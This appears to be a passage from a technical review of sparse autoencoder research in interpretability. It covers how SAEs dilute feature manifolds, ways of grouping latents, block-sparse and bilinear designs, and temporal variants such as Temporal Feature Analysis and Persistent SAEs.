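Bhalla and colleagues studied real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that varied mainly in one property, such as temperature, age, colour or year. For temperature, they changed the number in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Principal components of the activations showed curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. Steering between average activations changed the outputs smoothly, but Gupta and colleagues' results for weekdays show that smooth changes do not prove the intermediate points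 have a meaning of their own.

They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. None of these designs achieved compact capture. As they added latents to the group for a manifold, the explained variance kept rising even when the group had many more latents than the manifold spans dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

Individual latents still had recognisable roles. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit of a year, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade. For the days of the week, TopK latents divided the space by angle and ReLU latents divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory of receptive fields predicts.

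The SAEs were also more similar in how they represented manifolds than in their individual latents. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak similarity between atoms from different SAEs, but strong similarity between the SAEs' codes for points on a known manifold. Each SAE had divided the manifold differently, but the codes preserved much the same arrangement of points.

### Finding the groups

To use this arrangement, a researcher must know which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, but this can miss part of a manifold. In the example above, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the same circle even though they are orthogonal.

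Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are on together and which exclude each other. They replace each latent with a variable sᵢ that is 1 when the latent is on and −1 when it is off, then fit an Ising model, a type of model from statistical physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between latents i and j after taking the others into account. It is positive if the two tend to be on together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither gives any further information about the other. An algorithm then looks for groups of strongly coupled latents, ignoring the signs of the couplings.

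The signs of the couplings within a group show how the SAE represents the manifold. Most should be positive for capture, negative for shattering and mixed for dilution. The signs are not always reliable, however. The four atoms at right angles describe a circle compactly, but opposite atoms are never on together, so some of their couplings would be negative.

On Llama-3.1-8B, couplings separated nine latents for colours, days and temperatures more clearly than the similarity of their atoms did. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is on given that another is, did about as well. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing, which the researchers had not been looking for.

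The method works least well for dilution, where a group contains both positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues therefore check whether the codes in each group vary along only a few dimensions, but they still call the method a workaround. Couplings alone also can't show that a group describes a curve, because latents for seven separate weekdays would exclude one another just as latents around a continuous ring would.

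A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can search for its manifold without an SAE. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used the release dates of songs, films and books to find a curve for time in Llama 2-7b. Steering along this curve influenced the release year the model gave. The method needs labelled values, so it can't discover unexpected concepts such as measurement error.

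### Do larger SAEs keep dividing the same manifold?

Adding latents might only divide common manifolds more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE's latents as a limited supply that training distributes among concepts. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

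p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on that concept. A single direction needs only one latent, so if all concepts are single directions, N latents cover the N most common concepts. A manifold can keep lowering the loss as it receives more latents.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on each concept falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller than α, it grows more slowly, as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find about five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

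Real SAEs may avoid this problem. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on points from hollow spheres, the loss fell gradually as they added latents, and on some spheres the SAEs could use thousands. But when the points varied in their distance from the centre, as the strength of a concept probably does in real activations, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The four atoms at right angles are one such solution, with two latents for each of the plane's two dimensions.

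A likely reason is that a half-space that cuts a short arc from a circle of one size cuts a different arc, or none, from a circle of another size. This reassurance may not extend to TopK, which Michaud and colleagues did not test. Without separate biases, TopK's receptive fields depend only on direction, so it can divide circles of every size into the same angles.

It remains unknown whether real SAEs waste latents in this way, partly because α is hard to measure. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the frequencies of latents fell with exponents between 0.57 and 0.74, which Michaud and colleagues take to mean that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But their formula sets the exponent equal to 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative, which is on the side of the threshold where SAEs don't waste latents. The frequencies of latents could also differ from those of concepts, especially if several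 latents share one manifold.

The angles between atoms give some more direct evidence, because neighbouring atoms should be nearly parallel if many of them cover one low-dimensional manifold. Few atoms in the Gemma SAEs had nearly parallel neighbours. A meaningful share did in an SAE trained on InceptionV1, though some of those could be duplicates. The dilution in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that SAEs use more latents per manifold than they need, but it does not suggest that millions of latents collect on a few manifolds.

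### Lost information or a poor reading?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from interpreting latents one at a time, rather than from a failure of the SAEs themselves. Besides the disagreement between runs discussed earlier, they say that steering with one latent can push an activation off the manifold, and that a description of one latent can miss the shape it contributes to. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* supports the last point. In open models, SAE latents responded to ranges of positions in a line, but automatic descriptions often missed their role in counting.

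This explanation is convincing where a group of latents reconstructs a known manifold, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The agreement between codes from different SAEs also supports it. But it can't account for all the earlier failures. Absorption, for instance, can occur with two orthogonal directions and no curves.

An SAE can have good overall reconstruction and still fail to preserve a particular manifold. The TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B explained about 85% of the variance, so a manifold that contributes little to the total could be mostly in the unexplained 15%.

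Reading latents in groups also has limits. Bolik and colleagues found that texts with similar sets of active latents tended to have related meanings, but these sets matched people's judgements about categories no better than the model's original activations did. Splitting one curve into many latents also multiplies the interactions a researcher has to explain, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". A decoder made of blocks of atoms could leave fewer interactions to explain by keeping the directions for one concept together.

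Training equally flexible predictors of a property such as temperature on SAE codes and on the original activations would help show whether the SAE lost information about the property or kept it in a form that is hard to interpret. If the codes predicted the property as well as the activations did, the SAE would have kept the information. If they predicted it less well, no method of grouping latents could recover what was missing.

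## Decoders made of blocks of directions

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) groups an SAE's latents into blocks before training and turns each block on or off as a whole, so that the latents for a circle can stay together. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Structuring Sparsity* for activations that are sums of points on a few manifolds, the model that Bhalla and colleagues had proposed. Each concept gets a small subspace, and the latent values in an active block give the activation's position in that subspace.

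### One block per concept

The decoder assumes that activations have the form

x = Σ D_g z_g + ε, summed over the active blocks g

D_g holds the b atoms of block g, z_g holds b numbers, and ε is noise. With b = 1, this is the decoder of an ordinary SAE, except that the numbers can be negative.

Fel and colleagues tried three encoders. The Grassmannian version, named after the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given size, keeps the atoms within each block at length 1 and at right angles to one another. Its encoder reuses them:

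z_g = γ D_gᵀx if the norm ‖D_gᵀx‖ is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

Here γ is a single learned number that all the blocks share. The "vanilla" version also keeps the k blocks with the largest norms but learns separate encoder weights. The third version, group lasso, has a threshold for each block's norm and a penalty on the sum of the norms.

For an example in four dimensions, take two blocks with two atoms each:

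- Block 1: (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0)
- Block 2: (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1)

Let γ = 1 and k = 1, and let the activation be (3, 4, 0, 0). Its dot products with the atoms of block 1 are 3 and 4, so the block's norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Its dot products with the atoms of block 2 are 1.8 and 0, so that block's norm is 1.8. The encoder keeps block 1, the code is (3, 4) for block 1 and (0, 0) for block 2, and the decoder returns the activation exactly. The norm, 5, measures how strongly the concept is present, and the angle of (3, 4), about 53 degrees, locates the activation within the concept. The activation (−3, 4, 0, 0) would have the same norm but an angle of about 127 degrees.

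Because the numbers can be negative, one block of two atoms can describe a whole circle around the origin, while an ordinary SAE needs at least three latents to do so. But interference still causes errors in the one-step encoder. If block 1 is present at (3, 4) and block 2 at (2, 1), the activation is (4.2, 4, 1.6, 1). With k = 2, the encoder returns (4.2, 4) and (3.8, 1), because the first atoms of the two blocks overlap by 0.6. The subspaces of different blocks must therefore be nearly orthogonal, as individual atoms must be in an ordinary SAE.

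### What the blocks assume

The designer chooses the block size b before training, and every concept gets b dimensions. The design therefore still assumes, as TopK does, that all concepts have the same dimension. A concept that needs fewer than b dimensions leaves part of its block unused, and one that needs more must spread over several blocks. The design also assumes that few blocks are active at once, and the two top-k versions assume that this number is the same for every input.

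Blocks are selected by norm, and rotating the atoms within a block changes neither its norm nor its reconstruction, so the block's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. However, the coordinates must switch on together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies BSFs to models that control robots, points out that a block whose coordinates could be selected separately would break up into ordinary latents.

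Like TopK without biases, the Grassmannian version ignores an activation's length when it ranks the blocks. It also treats opposite directions alike. In the five-cluster example, A, B and C lie on one line through the origin, so they would turn on the same blocks. These three clusters would differ only in their positions inside those blocks, so a researcher who looked only at which blocks were on could not tell them apart.

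Fel and colleagues derive the design from a probability model. Suppose that each block is usually off and that, when it is on, every position within some maximum distance of the origin is equally likely. The most probable code then minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty counts blocks, regardless of how many numbers each one uses. This shows that block sparsity suits activations that arise in this way, but a network's activations may not. The model also contains no curves. A BSF can learn the plane that contains a circle, but a researcher has to plot the positions in that plane to see the circle.

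### Counting bits

Fel and colleagues trained BSFs and ordinary SAEs on activations from the vision model DINOv3. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so it could not show which block size was right. They turned to description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone at a chosen accuracy. The total has four parts:

- which blocks are on
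- the numbers inside them
- the error that remains, to the extent that the chosen accuracy requires correcting it
- a share of the cost of sending the dictionary, spread over all the activations

They set the accuracy at 80% of the variance because classifying images and dividing them into regions worked about as well at that level as with the original activations. Estimating depth needed about 90%.

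Blocks save the most bits in the first part. Specifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ of the number of possible choices, or about 148 bits for 16 of 4,096 blocks. If each block has three atoms, an SAE with the same atoms and as many active numbers needs about 449 bits to specify 48 of 12,288 latents. Larger blocks also leave less error to correct but require sending more numbers, so the total should be lowest at some intermediate size.

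For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the lowest total, which was lower than for single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. The best blocks were larger for the group lasso version. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three dimensions, so in some settings blocks had no advantage. The total changed little around its minimum, and Fel and colleagues consider only the general direction of the result reliable.

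Two choices in the calculation favour blocks. First, the comparison varied the block size but kept the number of blocks and of active blocks fixed, so the SAE had a third as many atoms and active numbers as a BSF with blocks of three. The bits needed for the extra atoms add little to the total when spread over many activations. Second, the formula treats every set of active latents as equally likely. If the SAE latents for neighbouring parts of a curve tend to switch on together, a code that used this pattern could send them in fewer bits. The result is evidence that blocks summarise DINOv3's activations efficiently, but the size of the advantage depends on these choices.

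To estimate how many dimensions a concept has, Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of the numbers in each block. The average stayed between two and four even when blocks had 16 dimensions, and they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional. But stable rank gives most of its weight to the strongest direction. They also report effective rank, and by that measure Grassmannian and vanilla blocks used about ten of their 16 dimensions. The typical concept may have a few strong dimensions and several weak ones, or large blocks may pick up variation that belongs to other concepts.

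### Curves and shadows

The clearest shape came from InceptionV1, where each curve-detecting neuron or SAE latent responds to only a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that was active for all orientations. As a curve rotated through 360 degrees, one component of the block's output went round once, another twice and a third three times. They accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. When the researchers fed the block a simple circle plus random noise, the second and third components all but disappeared, so they reflect structure in the network. The second may explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees.

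To look for blocks that tracked lighting in DINOv3, they rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions. One block followed the amount of sunlight and another followed the amount of shadow, whatever the object. This is good evidence that the network represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence for blocks, because the match with sunlight was in the block's norm, a single number that one ordinary latent might also track. In the image generator SDXL, they moved activations within blocks, and the pretzels, hats and cups of coffee in its pictures changed gradually.

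Blocks also detected ImageNet classes with higher F1 scores than SAE latents did. But for each class, the researchers used labels to choose the best direction inside each block, while a latent has only one direction. Larger blocks therefore had an advantage whether or not they matched real concepts.

### Concepts still split across blocks

Fel and colleagues tested recovery more directly on synthetic data. They built 128 concepts in 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, with four present at a time. For each concept, they took the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the concept's contribution it explained. The three BSFs averaged between 93% and 97%, while a TopK SAE reached 53% even with several atoms per concept. MFA, a competing design that describes each activation as a choice among subspaces instead of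 a sum of them, reached 38%. Summing the contributions of MFA's subspaces raised this to 88%, so the BSFs' advantage over MFA came largely from letting concepts add.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found lower recovery on similar data. They trained Grassmannian BSFs with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active, which they considered an ideal setting. A single block explained 77% of a concept's contribution on average, compared with 36% for an SAE. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 65%. When some concepts tended to occur together, the BSF stayed at 77% but the grouped latents fell to 59%, because the grouping relied on which latents were active together.

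Some concepts split between two blocks, and the concepts that split varied between runs. Every concept fitted in one block in at least one of ten runs, so no shape was inherently too hard to fit. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. The two blocks usually covered different directions of the same shape, whereas SAE latents that tile a curve cover different regions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that both blocks start to learn the concept early in training and then each specialises in what the other misses, but they do not fully understand the cause.

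Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one already chosen. The two competing blocks can then no longer be selected together, which pushes each to learn the whole concept. Once their overlap is large enough, the block that has been selected more often permanently excludes the other. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. The rule assumes that different concepts barely overlap, so it could suppress one of two related concepts, such as two breeds of dog.

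They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions instead of fixing the block size. With a perfect assignment of concepts to blocks, the mixture would have had a lower loss than equal blocks, but training did not find that assignment under any of four selection rules. Using plain norms selected the large blocks too often, and dividing by the expected norm favoured the small ones. Splitting also appeared in DINOv3 and CLIP, where removing a feature's effect required switching off quite a few blocks at once.

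### Letting the rank of a block adapt

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduce SASA, which keeps the blocks the same size but penalises the dimensions they use. SASA selects blocks by norm, as the vanilla BSF does. The product D_gE_g, where E_g holds the encoder weights of block g, maps an activation to that block's contribution. The penalty is λ times the sum of this map's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its main directions. Training can therefore shrink a direction to zero if it improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty.

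Their recovery guarantee covers a single concept whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. If a block has at least d dimensions, only one block can be on, and λ is below t²/d, then every best solution uses one block for practically all the activations, and that block spans exactly the concept's subspace.

For example, for a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, the best single block reconstructs each point at 0.9 times its true distance from the center. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.18, for a total loss of 0.19. If two blocks each covered two opposite quarters of the circle, both would still need two dimensions, and the lowest possible loss would rise to about 0.33. An ordinary sparsity penalty has the opposite effect, because Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding atoms inside the subspace then lowers the loss even when the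 existing atoms already span it.

The guarantee applies to the best solution, which training may not find, and does not cover activations that contain several concepts. In synthetic data with several concepts, the penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above 1. Blocks for eight-dimensional concepts kept a rank of 7.9.

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are a poor match for language, but SASA did well there on several measures. Dalili and Mahdavi trained it on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 blocks of six atoms and compared it with SAEs that had the same number of atoms:

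| | BatchTopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's predictions preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption for families such as weekdays | 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score for automatic explanations | 87.7% | 83.2% |

A classifier could use either one SASA block or up to six SAE latents to identify the member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions. The blocks' higher accuracy therefore supports the claim that they keep related information together. This grouping may also explain their lower score for explanations, since one description has to cover more varied uses. In Mistral 7B, adding a vector from the block for months raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%, while vectors from other blocks raised it to 8.3% at most.

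### Groups from captions and object labels

*Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) uses "group" in a different sense. Its method is meant to make an image and its caption turn on the same latents, which ordinary SAEs trained on CLIP often fail to do. Each atom is still a single direction, and a group consists of one latent's two values, zᵢ for the image and wᵢ for the caption. The penalty is the sum of √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²) over all latents. If the same latent has the value 3 for the image and 4 for the caption, the penalty is 5. If those values are on two different latents, it is 7. Training also masks the same random latents for both inputs, so both must be encoded with the remaining ones.

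Matching CIFAR-10 images with class names using only the codes gave 84% accuracy, compared with 66% for a TopK SAE and 92% for CLIP's original vectors. Kaushik and colleagues argue that separate latents for images and text come partly from how SAEs are trained, not only from the linear representation hypothesis. They prove that a shared dictionary exists whenever a split one does, but their proof allows an extra atom for every image-caption pair, so the shared dictionary could memorise the pairs.

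Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, add labels to a vanilla BSF. They argue that a block can hold a whole concept but does not ensure that training will keep the concept in one block, and cite Jerpelea and Ananthram's split concepts as evidence. Their method uses outlines of objects in photographs. It initializes one block per object category with the main directions of that category's patches. Training then rewards selected blocks for reconstructing the difference between an object and its background and for being active on the object.

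On DINOv3, this raised the share of that difference that a single block reconstructed from 21% to 43%, while explained variance fell from 80% to 77%. In models with 75 blocks, AI reviewers looked at pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block, and found a specific shared meaning in 93% of pairs with GGF and 60% with the vanilla BSF. But 75 blocks are very few for such varied activations, so the vanilla blocks probably had to combine unrelated content. In a separate test on object categories left out of the guidance, a single GGF block detected 66% of the images containing the object, compared with 57% for the vanilla BSF, at similar false alarm rates. Guidance therefore also helps with categories it didn't include, though much less. It also makes blocks fit human categories, which may not be the network's own.

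### Quadratic latents instead of blocks

A bilinear autoencoder changes what a single latent can compute. In the design of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, a latent multiplies two dot products:

zᵢ = (lᵢ·x)(rᵢ·x)

The decoder reconstructs the product of every pair of coordinates of x, instead of x itself. For x = (3, 4), these products are 9, 12, 12 and 16. An activation with n numbers has n² such products, but Dooms and Gauderis rearrange the loss so that training doesn't have to compute them all.

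In Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the main design combines squared dot products:

zᵢ = c₁(w₁·x)² + c₂(w₂·x)² + …

This is closely related to a BSF, because the squared norm of a Grassmannian block is a latent of this kind with equal weights. With unequal or negative weights, a latent can also respond to one direction only when another is absent, or respond only inside an ellipse. In the five-cluster example, the latent −x₁² − x₂² is −1 at A and −9 at the other four clusters, so a threshold between −9 and −1 isolates A, which no half-space can do.

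Unlike a block, a quadratic latent returns only one number, so it does not record a position on the manifold. To recover the position, researchers find the subspace from the latent's weights and project activations onto it. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years in this way. A quadratic latent also can't distinguish x from −x, because both have the same products. This helps if both directions represent one concept, but is a flaw if they represent opposites such as hot and cold. Dooms and colleagues report that combining several squares lowered the reconstruction error in language models. Versions with different assumptions about shape learned different latents but recovered the same subspace, much as the manifolds found by different SAEs were more alike than their individual latents.

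### One concept or two?

A block can hold several unrelated concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate line segments in one three-dimensional block, which they attribute to the fixed block size. When they trained a block-based crosscoder on two models at once, it often put a concept found only in one model into the same block as a concept found only in the other. Blocks from real networks can be harder to interpret. One SASA block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, which could be a single concept of calendar time or four concepts sharing a subspace.

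Training also favors merging concepts that often occur together, because using one block for both leaves room for another active block. Minimizing description length favors merging them too. When 16 of 4,096 blocks are already active, specifying one more takes about 8 bits, so a merged block saves those bits whenever both concepts are present. A shorter description is therefore not evidence that a block represents only one concept.

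Engels and colleagues' definition of reducibility suggests looking at the positions inside the block. If two concepts vary independently in strength, the positions fill a rectangle, whereas the positions for a circular concept form a ring. But shape alone can't always show whether a block holds one concept or two, because separate concepts that occur together may have related strengths, and a single concept such as location can have independent coordinates.

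Inputs that separate the two concepts are more informative. Suppose a block responds to photographs of skis on snow. If it has merged two concepts, photographs of skis in a shop and photographs of snow without skis should each fall along a fixed line in the block, and photographs with both should lie near the sum of the two. A researcher could also retrain with one-dimensional blocks on data in which skis and snow often appear apart. If the original block merged two concepts, each should get its own latent, while a true circle would need more latents, each covering an arc.

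Interventions could show whether the network treats the snow line and the ski line separately. If changing the position along the snow line affects the network's predictions about snow but not about skis, and changing the position along the ski line does the reverse, the block contains two concepts. When activations lie on a circle, changing one coordinate alone would usually move the activation off the circle, to a state that the network does not normally produce.

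## Designs that link neighbouring tokens and image patches

An SAE usually encodes each activation on its own. But a language model's activation for one word depends on the words before it, and neighbouring patches of a photograph often show the same object. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) showed that the usual training loss contains the assumption that neighbours' codes are unrelated. This becomes clear when we read the loss as a search for the most probable code.

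### The sparsity penalty as a prior

Suppose an activation is x = Dz plus random noise, and the noise in each coordinate is independent and Gaussian with variance σ². For a given code z, the probability density of x is then proportional to exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ²). Suppose also that codes with a larger sparsity penalty R(z) are less likely to begin with, so that the prior probability of a code is proportional to exp(−βR(z)). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

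p(z | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² − βR(z))

The most probable code is the one that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z), where λ = 2σ²β

This is the SAE's loss for one activation, without the decoder's offset. An SAE's encoder only approximates the best code, and the error is called the amortisation gap.

Training adds up this loss over many tokens. Write z(1), …, z(T) for the codes of T tokens. The total penalty is a sum with one term for each token, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

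p(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−βR(z(1))) × … × exp(−βR(z(T)))

A joint probability of this form describes independent variables, so under this prior, knowing which concepts are present at one token gives no information about those at the next. Every token's code also comes from the same distribution. TopK has the same effect because it limits active latents at each token separately. BatchTopK's limit covers a whole batch, but it does not depend on which tokens are neighbours.

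Suppose an SAE with two latents and λ = 0.1 encodes three tokens as (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with squared errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The latent values add up to 5, so the loss is 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 = 1. If the last token and its code move to the middle, the loss is still 1 because neither sum changes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* proves that this holds for any reordering of any number of image patches. A loss that also included the squared distances between neighbouring codes would differ between the two orders, because those distances add up to 5 in the original order and 10 in the new one.

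The codes of neighbouring activations can be dependent even under an independent prior, because the encoder gives similar activations similar codes. The prior matters most when several codes explain an activation about equally well, because the loss then does not favour the one that fits the neighbours.

### How much activations depend on context

Lubana and colleagues looked for dependence between tokens in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, roughly the number of independent ways those activations vary from text to text. This dimension rose steadily along a passage but stayed nearly constant in artificial sequences whose statistics did not change with position. They then approximated each activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it, which accounted for up to 80% of the variance with 500 tokens of context.

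The 80% figure probably overstates how much the context reveals, because a sum of 500 vectors can match a good part of almost any vector. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 22% of a typical vector's squared length if the activations spread evenly in all directions. Activations concentrated in a few directions would be even easier to match.

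The rising dimension is a problem mainly for SAEs that fix the number of active latents for each token. A ReLU or BatchTopK SAE can activate more latents late in a text, even though its prior does not make this more likely.

Lubana and colleagues also prove a proposition about what happens when an SAE has too few active latents. Suppose the activations near a point x lie on a smooth manifold with m dimensions, and the SAE uses K latents at a time. If K is no larger than m and the reconstruction error is low, there are points near x for which different sets of latents are on. They call this support switching. The reason is that a fixed set of K latents can produce reconstructions in at most K dimensions. With K = 1, for instance, a latent can reconstruct only the points on a ray. If the activations near (1, 1) fill a small disc, the ray crosses the disc along a single line, so the SAE needs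 other latents for the rest. (When K equals m, the result needs some further condition, such as curvature, because one latent can follow a straight ray without switching.)

Support switching is a local version of the manifold tiling described earlier, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that it also contributes to feature splitting. The proposition does not involve time. It applies to long texts only if the dimension of the activations grows to reach the number of active latents.

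### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues' own design, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each code into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that is new:

x̂(t) = D(p(t) + n(t))

The encoder works in three steps:

1. A linear map and a ReLU encode the current activation and all the earlier ones.
2. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of them. This gives the predictable code p(t).
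3. The encoder subtracts Dp(t) from x(t) and encodes the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK. This gives the novel code n(t).

Only the novel code has to be sparse, so the design assumes independence between tokens only for new information. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could also be wrong.

Suppose the earlier activations all point along (1, 0), the current activation is (3, 1), and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the larger coefficient, 3, and drops the change, (0, 1). If the predictable part is (3, 0), the remainder is (0, 1), and the one active latent in the novel code represents the change. The current activation helps to choose which earlier ones to average, so the predictable code is not a forecast from the earlier activations alone.

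After training on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, the design explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. Explained variance excludes whatever all activations have in common, so much of the predictable part may be a shared component rather than the content of a particular text.

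To test whether the predictable code follows events, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Novel codes and ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. Clustering a story's tokens by their predictable codes gave groups that roughly matched its events, while clustering them by ordinary SAE codes tended to group repeated words, such as every "and".

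Garden-path sentences are grammatical but lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", the word "old" is a noun and "man" is a verb. A language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "man" cannot reflect "the boat", and Lubana and colleagues expected it to represent both readings. The codes for the subject and the verb should then be about as similar as in an unambiguous sentence such as "The sailors man the boat". Across 50 pairs of sentences, the predictable codes showed this pattern, while the similarity between ordinary SAE codes differed greatly between the two sentences. But a code that varies little from word to word would also pass this test, even if it did not reflect the grammar. Clustering the words gives more direct evidence. In the examples shown, the predictable codes linked words according to the correct reading, while BatchTopK codes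 linked them according to the misleading one.

The researchers trained the tools on the base version of Gemma but applied them to 1,000 conversations with the chat version. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, only the predictable codes clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. Conversations also traced a much smoother path in the predictable codes, which scored about 2 on a measure of how much a path twists and turns, while the other codes scored between 25 and 30.

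In one experiment, the researchers assigned nine familiar words to the points of a graph and gave the model a long random walk along its connections. The model learned from this prompt which words could follow which, and the predictable codes formed a map of the graph. For four of the nine words, moving the last token to another word's place on this map changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implied. No other code produced the expected change.

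The method worked better in some settings than in others. On Llama, the novel code often took over the reconstruction late in training until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part never dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a model discards context it no longer needs as it prepares to output the next token. If so, an ordinary SAE's assumption could be reasonable for late layers.

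### A timescale for each latent

Temporal Feature Analysis fixes in advance which part of the code carries context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead uses training to set how long each latent should last.

The first experiment used ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. When a latent turns on, the activation points more strongly than usual along the latent's atom, and the experiment measured how much of this increase remained some tokens later. The control used shuffled documents made by joining sentences from different sources, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the common subject. The fitted curves imply that the increase after 64 tokens is about 26% of its size after one token in natural documents, compared with 2% to 3% in shuffled documents.

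The codes of earlier tokens also helped slightly to reconstruct later activations. Adding the previous token's code, with a separate weight for each latent, removed at most 0.9% of the reconstruction error, while adding codes from shuffled documents removed none.

In a Persistent SAE, each latent has a running value h as well as the new value a that the encoder computes at each token. For latent i,

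hᵢ(t) = ρᵢhᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − ρᵢ)aᵢ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the running values. Training sets the persistence ρᵢ, a number between 0 and 0.999, along with the other parameters. If the new value is 4 at one token and 0 at the next two, the running values are 3.6, 0.36 and 0.036 for a latent with ρ = 0.1, and 0.4, 0.36 and 0.324 for one with ρ = 0.9. A latent with a high ρ therefore needs repeated evidence to reach a high value, but it also fades more slowly.

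Most latents were fast. On Pythia-160M, the median persistence was about 0.13, and 95% of latents were below about 0.45, so they lost more than half of their value at each token unless something renewed it. The median was higher in larger models and reached 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Fast latents responded to phrases such as "U.S. Pat. No.", while slow ones responded to subjects such as cosmology or cancer research. Slow latents also turned on more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, where language models may gather information from the preceding text.

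Persistent SAEs with 16,384 latents and about 20 new values per token explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK. This comparison somewhat favours the persistent SAEs, because old values carry over and the decoder reads about 500 nonzero running values per token. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest values, the Gemma figure fell to 69%, against 72% for BatchTopK under the same rule.

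Temporal Feature Analysis depends much more on having many nonzero values. Luo and colleagues trained it with the same dictionary size and found about 3,700 nonzero entries per token on Gemma, nearly all of them in the predictable code. It explained 62% of the variance, although Lubana and colleagues, who trained it on twice as many tokens, had found it equal to BatchTopK. The extra training may account for some of the difference. A code with thousands of active entries is no longer a short list of concepts, so researchers have to study it through similarities between tokens instead of reading its latents one by one.

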